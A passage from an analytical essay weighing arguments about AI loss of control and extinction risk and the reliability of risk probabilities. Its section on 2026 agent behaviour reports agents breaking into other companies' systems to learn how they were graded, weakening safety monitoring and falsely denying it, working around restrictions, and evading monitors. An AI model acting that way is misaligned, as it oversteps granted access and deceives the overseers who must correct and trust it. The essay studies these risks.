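*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* also points out that the full study gives more cause for worry than Vermeer's short account of it. The researchers treated two of the three ways an AI might bring about nuclear war as serious risks, and ruled out extinction only because they thought people would survive the resulting nuclear winter. In the pandemic scenario, they assumed an AI would need generally capable robots to be widespread. The Observatory replies that the AI might hire people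 or persuade them to help. That seems possible for the early steps, when the helpers needn't know the purpose, but it is harder to imagine people still helping once they could see that everyone was dying.

### Official assessments since 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the most broadly backed official assessment. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the series. For this edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the contents.

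They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains that this could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. These conditions are much less demanding than the four that Vermeer's team set for extinction, since a system could meet them all without having a goal of harming anyone. The experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

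AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, another summary, adds that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. That judgement is ten months old. The report also finds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that some exploit loopholes in the tests. These findings weaken the judgement, because a test may miss a dangerous ability if the model behaves differently while being tested.

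Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) gives the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own section, alongside the testing of individual systems.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls loss of control risks "increasingly plausible", citing warning signs such as deception in advanced models, and says that nobody is addressing them. A 2026 RAND paper predicts that misbehaving AI, from small errors to incidents that cause physical damage, will become a permanent feature of the global risk environment. Neither describes takeover as a philosophers' thought exercise, though most of the incidents they cover would be far smaller than a takeover.

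Willis and colleagues considered planning for response and recovery "not applicable" to AI, because nobody knows what form a catastrophe would take, whereas the preparedness report argues that emergency protocols could reduce the harm. The preparedness report's view is better for limited failures, since a hospital or a power company can practise working without an AI system whatever made it fail. The earlier conclusion is more convincing for a permanent loss of control, because recovery plans assume that people will still be able to carry them out.

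## The argument that loss of control is unlikely

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone, while other critics doubt that it would take control at all. James Fodor made an early, detailed case for this view in a 2020 review of *The Precipice*. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 1 in 2,000, compared with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10.

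### Fodor's four conditions

Fodor gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the century. He then gave a 10% chance to each of three further conditions: that the system could displace humanity, that it would have a reason to, and that the result would be extinction or permanent rule. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%. He offered the numbers to show where he and Ord disagreed, and asked readers not to take them very seriously.

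Fodor and Ord both gave AGI a 50% chance, but Fodor thought the evidence for it was poor. He argued that AI researchers have no training in forecasting technology. He also thought Ord made too much of programs that learned Atari games, where a player has few possible moves, a full view of the game and a clear score. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that newer game-playing programs no longer needed any of these except a clear score. In March 2023 he added that ChatGPT and similar systems didn't need that either. Fodor's criticism of the evidence is now the most dated part of his review, but it hardly affects his conclusion, because his overall estimate would only double to 0.1% if AGI were certain.

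Fodor's doubts about whether an AI could gain power are more serious. Human brains have changed little in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Ord cites Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as examples of conquest by words, but they were not the greatest minds of their generation. They took over existing power structures by inspiring loyalty and fear, which Fodor thought a machine without a body would struggle to do. Its human deputies might also turn on it.

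Shah answered that the word "intelligence" doesn't matter. He saw a real chance that future AI systems would have more than people do of whatever ability lets an agent dominate the world. This reading preserves Ord's premise but makes it harder to satisfy, because a system could be brilliant at science and still lack that ability. Shah also thought a machine could deal with people through a laptop screen, as people were doing with each other during the pandemic. He gave only a 5% chance that one AI system could overpower everyone else, since he expected many systems to exist side by side.

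Fodor also questioned Ord's assumption that the machine would maximise a reward. People often settle for a good enough result, follow habits and avoid risks, and a machine that behaved this way might never have a reason to seize power. Shah accepted this criticism and said he preferred an argument from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that AI researchers have aimed to build machines that achieve whatever objective people specify. If they fully succeeded, a badly specified objective would be disastrous, so researchers need a different aim.

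Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, found even that version unconvincing. He agreed that perfect optimisers would be dangerous, but said that nothing people train comes close to one. He compared the argument to a warning against building bigger bombs because a big enough bomb would collapse into a black hole. Shah replied that he would take that warning seriously if nobody knew what size was too big. Ngo still worried about AI, mainly because training might give a system goals that nobody intended. People worried about AI therefore also recognised the weakness Fodor had found in Ord's argument, but they had other reasons for their worry.

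The last condition, that the AI's rule be permanent, is the weakest part of Fodor's estimate. He argued that an AI ruling over humanity could change its goals, as people do, so its rule need not last. Shah put the chance of humanity being rescued this way below 1%, because he saw little reason to expect a system hostile enough to subjugate people to become kinder later. Replacing Fodor's 10% for permanence with 99% raises the total from 0.05% to about 0.5%.

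Shah himself put the risk from a single dominant system at about 1%. He preferred to consider many systems acting together, and put the probability of AGI at 80%, of a successful joint takeover at 10% and of that takeover being permanent at 99%, or about 8% overall. His estimate therefore depended heavily on whether AI systems would keep one another in check or join forces.

### AI as normal technology

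Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case that humans will keep control of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to put a probability on catastrophe, for reasons covered in the next section.

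Their case begins with the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations eventually rebuild their work around them. For example, factory owners gained little when they simply replaced their steam engines with electric ones. The large gains took about forty years, because owners first had to redesign their factories around the production line and train workers differently.

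AI adoption also looks slow when measured by use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already spotted.

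Unreliability is one cause of the delay. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described two agents that each complete 70% of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70%, so a business can safely give it those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so it would complete a job with ten such steps less than 3% of the time. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

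Slow adoption would give people time to find problems before AI systems held much responsibility. That is a good argument against a sudden handover of the economy, but it has little bearing on a system that acts without permission. The journalist Derek Thompson made a related point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), where he accepted the forecast of slow economic change but not the optimism about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything.

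Unreliability is also less of an obstacle to an attacker than to a business. If a hundred agents each have an independent 5% chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99%.

### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power (the ability to change one's surroundings), and argue that people can prevent a capable system from gaining a dangerous amount of power. Those who fear superintelligence usually expect such prevention to fail, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals.

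Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become far more capable than people. They argue that modern humans can do much more than their ancestors because of knowledge and tools, not better brains. AI is another tool, so the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. Chess is an exception, since a player with a chess computer can hardly do better than copy its moves. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

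The main reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and others behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It disputes six of the essay's claims, including that adoption will be slow, that superintelligence is impossible and that control without alignment is enough. Alexander argued that there was no evolutionary pressure to make humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, because they were comparing AI with people who have tools and training.

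That answer deals with the argument about evolution but does not settle the disagreement. A person with an AI adviser outperforms the adviser only if the person contributes something. If AI judgement improves until people do best by accepting its advice, as in chess, all of the combined team's ability will come from the AI. Whether that happens is an empirical question, which the two predictions partly test.

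The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only just, since the best AI systems came close to matching professional forecasters in summer 2026. The persuasion prediction has held up less well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected in advance that people often give to charity willingly, so donations don't show that AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. That objection still stands, but it would be unwise to base a safety plan on it.

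To keep AI under control, they recommend measures that work whatever a system's goals are. One is the security rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs. For example, a company might let an AI bookkeeper prepare payments but require a person to release any above $1,000, and cap the daily total. The bookkeeper might be badly misaligned and still be unable to empty the account. Other measures include automatic shutdown at preset limits, reversible actions, and simpler AI systems that monitor more capable ones.

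Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will have good reasons to adopt such measures, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo led the market while the more aggressive Cruise and Uber failed. They give social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to one product and regulators acted slowly. Ord's gradual slide into a future run by AI looks more like social media than a car crash, since each small transfer of authority might seem to be working. Their essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions could be strongest.

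Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down long before giving it control of anything important. This is persuasive for systems that misbehave openly, but a system could pass a test by recognising it and behaving well for that reason. Carlsmith and Soares worry most about this case. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and argue that defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internal workings.

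### Resilience or restriction

Because they expect some failures, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. For a biological attack, this might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because the technical knowledge is already widespread and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard. In May 2026 they wrote that limiting access could gain a few months at most, because freely available models were only that far behind. Relying on such limits would also leave society exposed when the limits failed.

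The argument is strong for cyberattacks and pandemics. It is weaker for a permanent loss of control, because people can recover only while they still have the power to act. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course.

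*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to the whole framework on simpler grounds, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show the technology is like earlier ones. The objection is fair. Electricity also spread slowly, but an AI system might try to get around its restrictions, which a generator can't do.

### Whether self-improvement would run away

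In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that their framework held "unless and until" a break with the past of this kind occurred. So their case depends partly on what self-improvement could do.

Thorstad gives the most systematic reasons for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving systems would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed people. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim with too little evidence, and argues that growth usually slows because good ideas become harder to find.

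A simple model shows when the rising difficulty of research would be enough to prevent runaway progress. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and each doubling of their ability doubles the amount of research they do each month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and the first takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, and even an endless series of doublings would fit into 48 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down.

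One of Thorstad's examples is computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That increase was spread over about twenty doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before. In the model, a 15% increase is well inside the range that leads to a runaway.

Thorstad's point about the returns to computing power is therefore more important. He notes that exponential growth in computing has brought only roughly linear improvement in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. If doubling the inputs adds a fixed amount of ability instead of doubling it, the model's central assumption is false.

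Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI made nine-tenths of AI research instantaneous but the remaining tenth, such as waiting for experiments to run, took as long as before, research would go at most ten times as fast. Physical limits on energy and chips would slow it further. But even that speed would be alarming, because it would fit a decade of progress into a year. His arguments are better evidence against an unlimited explosion than against a burst of progress that governments couldn't keep up with.

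Narayanan also points to limits outside the laboratory. A medical treatment needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, however clever its designer, and the mathematics of chaos rules out precise weather forecasts a year ahead. He adds that "recursive self-improvement" could mean anything from automatically tuning a model to replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) goes further and argues that superintelligence is many key innovations away, if it is possible at all, and that companies use the idea of self-improvement to avoid explaining how they would get there.

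Results in mathematics have made that confidence harder to defend. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In his keynote three months earlier, Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow fields. The OpenAI manuscripts add many more possible counterexamples.

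He had also said that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, which is unusually easy in mathematics but only partly possible in AI research. A program can measure whether a model runs faster, but not whether a research direction is worth five years of work. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their August 2026 essay, which concluded from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that models given research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

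Machines are nevertheless doing more of the work. In a note on Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated the company's development work, Narayanan wrote that the second-highest level of automation was rising towards 100% while the highest, apparently full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. He doubts that even complete automation of tasks would bring a sudden change, because people would still handle the parts that nobody can specify. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control and warns that fully closed-loop self-improvement could remove it. He thinks regulators should focus on that process, which on this point puts him close to people who fear a takeover.

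This evidence doesn't show whether self-improvement would eventually run away, because no system has yet improved itself without people. Even if self-improvement stayed slow, that wouldn't settle whether people would keep control. Ord already considers a runaway unlikely, and the gradual path to catastrophe he describes doesn't require one.

### LeCun's case for controllable machines

LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero, thinks people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this desire evolved in competing social animals, and that machines would not have it unless someone built it in. This is a good reply to science-fiction scenarios, but Ord's argument does not assume such a desire. In a public exchange with LeCun that year, Russell illustrated the off-switch problem with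 a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off.

LeCun answered that competent engineers would add safeguards to the robot's objective and correct it when something went wrong. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes how he would build such a machine. One part predicts the results of possible actions, another scores each prediction, and the machine takes the action with the best score. Engineers fix some of the scoring rules, and the machine cannot learn to change them. A kitchen robot might give a very bad score to any plan that moves a knife near a person. It would reject those plans whatever its owner asked for.

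The design's advantage is that its rule applies to every decision and does not depend on good behavior learned in training. But it requires the machine to predict harm correctly and the engineers to describe that harm in advance. Engineers can describe a knife near a person fairly easily, but they would find it harder to describe humanity gradually losing control over its future, and a capable planner might find a route to that outcome that no rule covers.

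The leading models of 2026 are language models whose behaviour comes from training, not machines of the kind LeCun proposes, so their failures don't refute his proposal. The proposal also offers no reassurance about these models. It could support a low estimate of the risk only if he is also right that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and their recent progress makes it less likely that he is.

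### How agents behaved in 2026

The most serious incident so far became public in July 2026. During a test, hundreds of OpenAI agents had gained access to the internet and broken into another company's systems to find out how their work was being graded. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists further disclosures over the next two months. In one, Google admitted that its models had broken into three companies' systems in May without Google's knowledge.

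By mid-October, Fortune had counted 19 published cases of misbehaving OpenAI agents, most of them from May or June. ABC News then reported two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents had falsely denied doing so. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described its models taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

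Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that these incidents exposed mistakes in their original essay. They had paid too little attention to danger during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. Admitting the first mistake is a substantial concession, because they had said that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and slow deployment cannot protect anyone from a system that escapes during a test.

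They argue that the incidents also support their claim that dangerous behaviour appears in mild forms before it becomes catastrophic. They point out that the agents were far from causing serious harm and hid their actions poorly, and that the public reacted fiercely. The record largely supports this account. Anthropic judged that its own cases had minimal effects, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

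Companies were better at correcting failures than at detecting them. Some affected organisations learned of an incident only months later. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that outside testers had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The evidence is also unavoidably biased, because an agent that hid its actions well would not appear in any list of incidents. The published cases show that companies catch some failures, but not what share they catch.

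The agents in the July incident were trying to do well on an evaluation, and they gained access to another company's computers to do so. This is a small, temporary example of the instrumental reasoning that Ord describes, so it weakens Fodor's suggestion that only an unusual kind of machine would behave this way. It doesn't show that the same systems would seek lasting power over people, which requires aims that extend far beyond one task.

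Some critics still see only a problem of supervision. In the newsletter post *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026), SE Gyges argues that current AI depends on people for electricity, hardware and maintenance, so people can turn it off. Gyges adds that companies have watched their systems more closely since July and that no big incident has followed. This describes today's systems reasonably well, but switching off a machine works only if someone notices in time that they should, which requires oversight to keep up with capability.

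The UK AI Security Institute found signs that monitoring is not keeping up with AI models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which overseers have relied on to see what a model is doing. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In one set of tests, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, and recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the researchers had asked for the escape, the tests measured whether models could do this, not whether they were inclined to.

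These results weaken the claim that control without alignment is achievable. Such control assumes that a system may have the wrong goals and relies on people, or simpler machines, to catch it. The models are getting better at avoiding notice, which makes that harder and means the July agents' clumsiness is unlikely to last. Examining a model's internal workings, which Narayanan and Kapoor counted as an advantage for defenders, may make up for some of the loss. Anthropic's interpretability team now uses such tools in its monitoring, but Jack Lindsey wrote for the team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

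Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods would have prevented the July break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools and companies organised to apply them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace if that investment happens. In 2025 they had written that keeping AI under control would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

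## Whether the probabilities can be trusted

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they refuse to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They don't mind researchers forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately, but they object to governments relying on them, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification. If officials banned the free release of powerful models because the risk of extinction was 10%, a researcher who lost access could fairly ask how they arrived at that figure.

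### Where a probability could come from

Most risk figures come from past frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor see no usable reference class for AI extinction. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or keep control of it.

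The choice of starting point can change the estimate greatly. The forum post *ai might kill everyone* put the chance of doom at a few percent. A commenter started from the typical mammal species, which lasts about a million years and so has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out in any decade, and guessed 1 in 10 million for humans over the next ten years. Starting from the other human species that once lived alongside ours, all now extinct, would give a far higher number.

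More data wouldn't necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal considers a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a regular pattern, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends it by another factor of ten million. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

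A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate how much rarer the large ones are. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI are forecasts that compare the computing power of machines with the human brain's. These depend on much shakier assumptions, and they cover when AGI might arrive but not whether people could control it.

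That leaves personal judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation anyone might offer in the participants' written reasons, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. The tournament's later accuracy check doesn't show whose judgement to trust on extinction either.

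Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better.

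That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about a thousand of those questions would have a true probability below 1%, so a contest limited to rare events could expose the exaggeration with about that many. More seriously, skill at predicting floods or coups may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

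Gold (2026), a software engineer, made a similar complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Gold thinks most people who hear that number from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. That criticism of the number is fair, but Hubinger's experience is still relevant to one part of the question, which is how well developers can control the systems they have now.

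Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule mentioned above also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the highest figure in their range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons for underestimating the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a good rule for making law, but listing only reasons for overestimating the risk can't show that the estimates are too high on balance.

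### What a decision implies

The usual reply is that officials can't avoid probabilities. Whatever they do about AI, they act as if the risk were high or low, and others can at least criticise a written guess. titotal describes a version of this argument from an old blog post by Scott Alexander. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so their guess contains some information.

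A government's decisions about AI can imply a range for the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a government values the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion. A safety programme that costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worth the money if the risk × 0.1 × $100 trillion is more than $10 billion, which means a risk above 0.1%. A halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion and cuts the risk by half is worth it only if the risk is above 20%. A government that funded the programme and rejected the halt would be acting as if the risk were between 0.1% and 20%.

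The reply is correct that people still make a judgement when they refuse to state it, but that judgement can be very rough. This government could ignore the dispute between people who estimate 0.4% and those who estimate 10%, because both groups would recommend the same two decisions. The need to decide also doesn't make anybody's estimate more accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. The objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised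 to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay.

Another commenter pointed out that choosing a policy requires estimating how much it would change the risk. For asteroids, analysts can work out the danger if nobody acts and how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because the danger exists only if people build the systems, and companies try to make those systems controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful. The "tenth" and the "half" in the example above are as hard to justify as the estimate of the risk itself.

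A large enough value placed on the loss can also outweigh every other factor. If the government counted everyone who might ever live and raised the loss a millionfold, the halt would be worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 5 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

### The optimizer's curse

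Ranking the threats adds another source of error, because the highest estimate is probably too high even if the estimators are unbiased. Suppose three threats each have a true risk of 1%, and an analyst is equally likely to estimate each at 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Any single estimate is then as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high.

Suppose three threats are equally probable, and an analyst's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be too low, correct, or too high at 10%. When the analyst ranks the threats, the top estimate is too high if at least one of the three is 10%, and the chance of that is 1 − (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 70%. The top estimate is correct 26% of the time, and it is too low only if all three are, which happens 4% of the time. This tendency for the top-ranked estimate to be too high is called the optimizer's curse.

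The curse is weaker if the true risks differ a lot. Suppose one threat has a true risk of 1% and the other two have 0.001% each. Errors of a factor of ten cannot change the order, because the lowest estimate for the dangerous threat is 0.1% and the highest for the others is 0.01%. The top estimate is then as likely to be too low as too high.

How much the curse may have inflated Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI therefore depends on how large his errors were. If all his estimates were within a factor of 3, as the caption of his table suggests, the curse could have inflated the AI figure by a factor of 3 at most. Aird thought the errors might well be larger.

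### A simulation with a hundred threats

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (June 2026), titotal tried to measure the effect with a simulation. It starts with 100 imaginary threats whose true risks follow a power law, which also roughly fits earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks. The lowest possible risk is 1 in 10 million, and threats ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. Each threat then gets an estimate with a random error, and about 68% of the time the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the true risk. titotal based the size of the error on how widely experts' answers vary.

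Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000 times. In one run, the apparent winner had an estimated risk of 6.64% and a true risk of 0.00002%. Changing the assumptions made a large difference:

| Assumptions | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats | about 1,000 times |
| 100 threats | about 60,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million times |
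| 100 threats, true risks more spread out, typical error a factor of about 30 | more than 100 times |

titotal ran the last version in reply to a commenter, dan.pandori, who thought the choice of numbers fully explained the result. In the original simulation, the true risks mostly differ by a factor of about 100, while the estimates range over a factor of 100 million. Real threats surely differ by more than that, and experts may be less wildly wrong. But even a hundredfold overestimate would matter, since it would turn a 10% estimate into a 0.1% risk.

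Another commenter, Jack_S, made a more damaging objection, that the simulation leaves out genuinely dangerous threats by assumption. With the original settings, there is indeed only about a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1%. Anyone who accepts those settings is therefore 99.9% sure that no threat is that dangerous before considering any evidence about AI, so the simulation can't also be evidence that AI is safe. titotal admits that the power law is the most likely flaw, and that nobody can check the model against real extinctions. titotal doesn't claim that 50,000 is the right correction, only that large overestimates are likely.

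The standard correction for the curse is to pull each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and to pull noisier estimates harder. Suppose an analyst expects a typical threat to have a risk of about 1 in 100,000, give or take a factor of 10, and then gets an estimate of 10% with a typical error of a factor of 100. The estimate is four powers of ten higher than the analyst expected. The correction keeps 1² / (1² + 2²), or a fifth, of that distance, so the corrected figure is 0.8 powers of ten higher than expected, or about 1 in 16,000.

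If the analyst instead expects threats to vary by a factor of 100 and trusts the estimate to within a factor of 10, the estimate keeps four-fifths of the distance. The answer is then 1.6%, which is 250 times the first answer. Jim Buhler, another commenter, asked where such expectations could come from. A charity evaluator can compare a new health programme with many earlier ones, but nobody has a set of measured existential risks. Correcting for the curse therefore raises the same dispute as Ord's choice of a starting probability.

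The curse also affects which threats people should work on. In another comment on titotal's post, MaxReith noted that if every estimate is equally noisy, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even if that estimate is inflated. That changes if some estimates are much noisier than others. titotal tested this with 50 well-understood threats and 50 speculative ones. Both groups had the same range of true risks, but the estimates for the speculative threats had much larger errors. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the evidence on AI is surely noisier. Someone could therefore accept his estimates as honest best guesses and still think nuclear war is the greater danger.

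### Whether AI came first by luck

titotal suspects that a few early writers happened to overestimate AI and that their community passed the error on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, considered a war fought with nanotechnology the greatest threat in 1999 and switched to AI a few years later. The people who drew up later rankings often knew one another and read one another's work. Jack_S replied that several people had identified AI as a danger before anyone ranked or quantified it. He added that scientists from other backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, came to share the concern because of the arguments.

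Both accounts are partly right. Some numbers were clearly passed on, since Pamlin and Armstrong based their 0–10% range for AI partly on the Oxford questionnaire. But readers can examine Ord's or Carlsmith's reasoning step by step without knowing where AI came in any ranking. The curse can affect arguments too, because a person who looks into a hundred possible dangers and remembers the most convincing case will sometimes remember a wrong one. Successful predictions help distinguish a good argument from one that only happened to look convincing. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents fits Ord's argument about instrumental goals, which is some evidence that AI's place on the list isn't just luck.

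A new set of estimates is another check on the ranking, because random errors wouldn't keep placing the same threat high on the list. Superforecasters in 2022 also ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, though they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The check is imperfect because they could have seen earlier rankings. It still supports AI's high place on the list more than it supports any particular probability.

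### Anchoring and the language models

People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to the last one they heard, even if it is irrelevant, which psychologists call anchoring. In a well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations after seeing a roulette wheel stop on a high number. titotal thinks anchoring best explains why the public's estimate of AI extinction fell so steeply when researchers mentioned rare events and asked for odds.

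Published estimates can also anchor later ones. If a prominent researcher guesses 5%, a colleague may answer 4% or 7%, and 5% soon seems like the moderate view, though 0.1% might have seemed moderate if it had been the first guess. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in future tournaments that pay people to predict one another's forecasts, because the medians from 2022 are an obvious starting point, and estimates would then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

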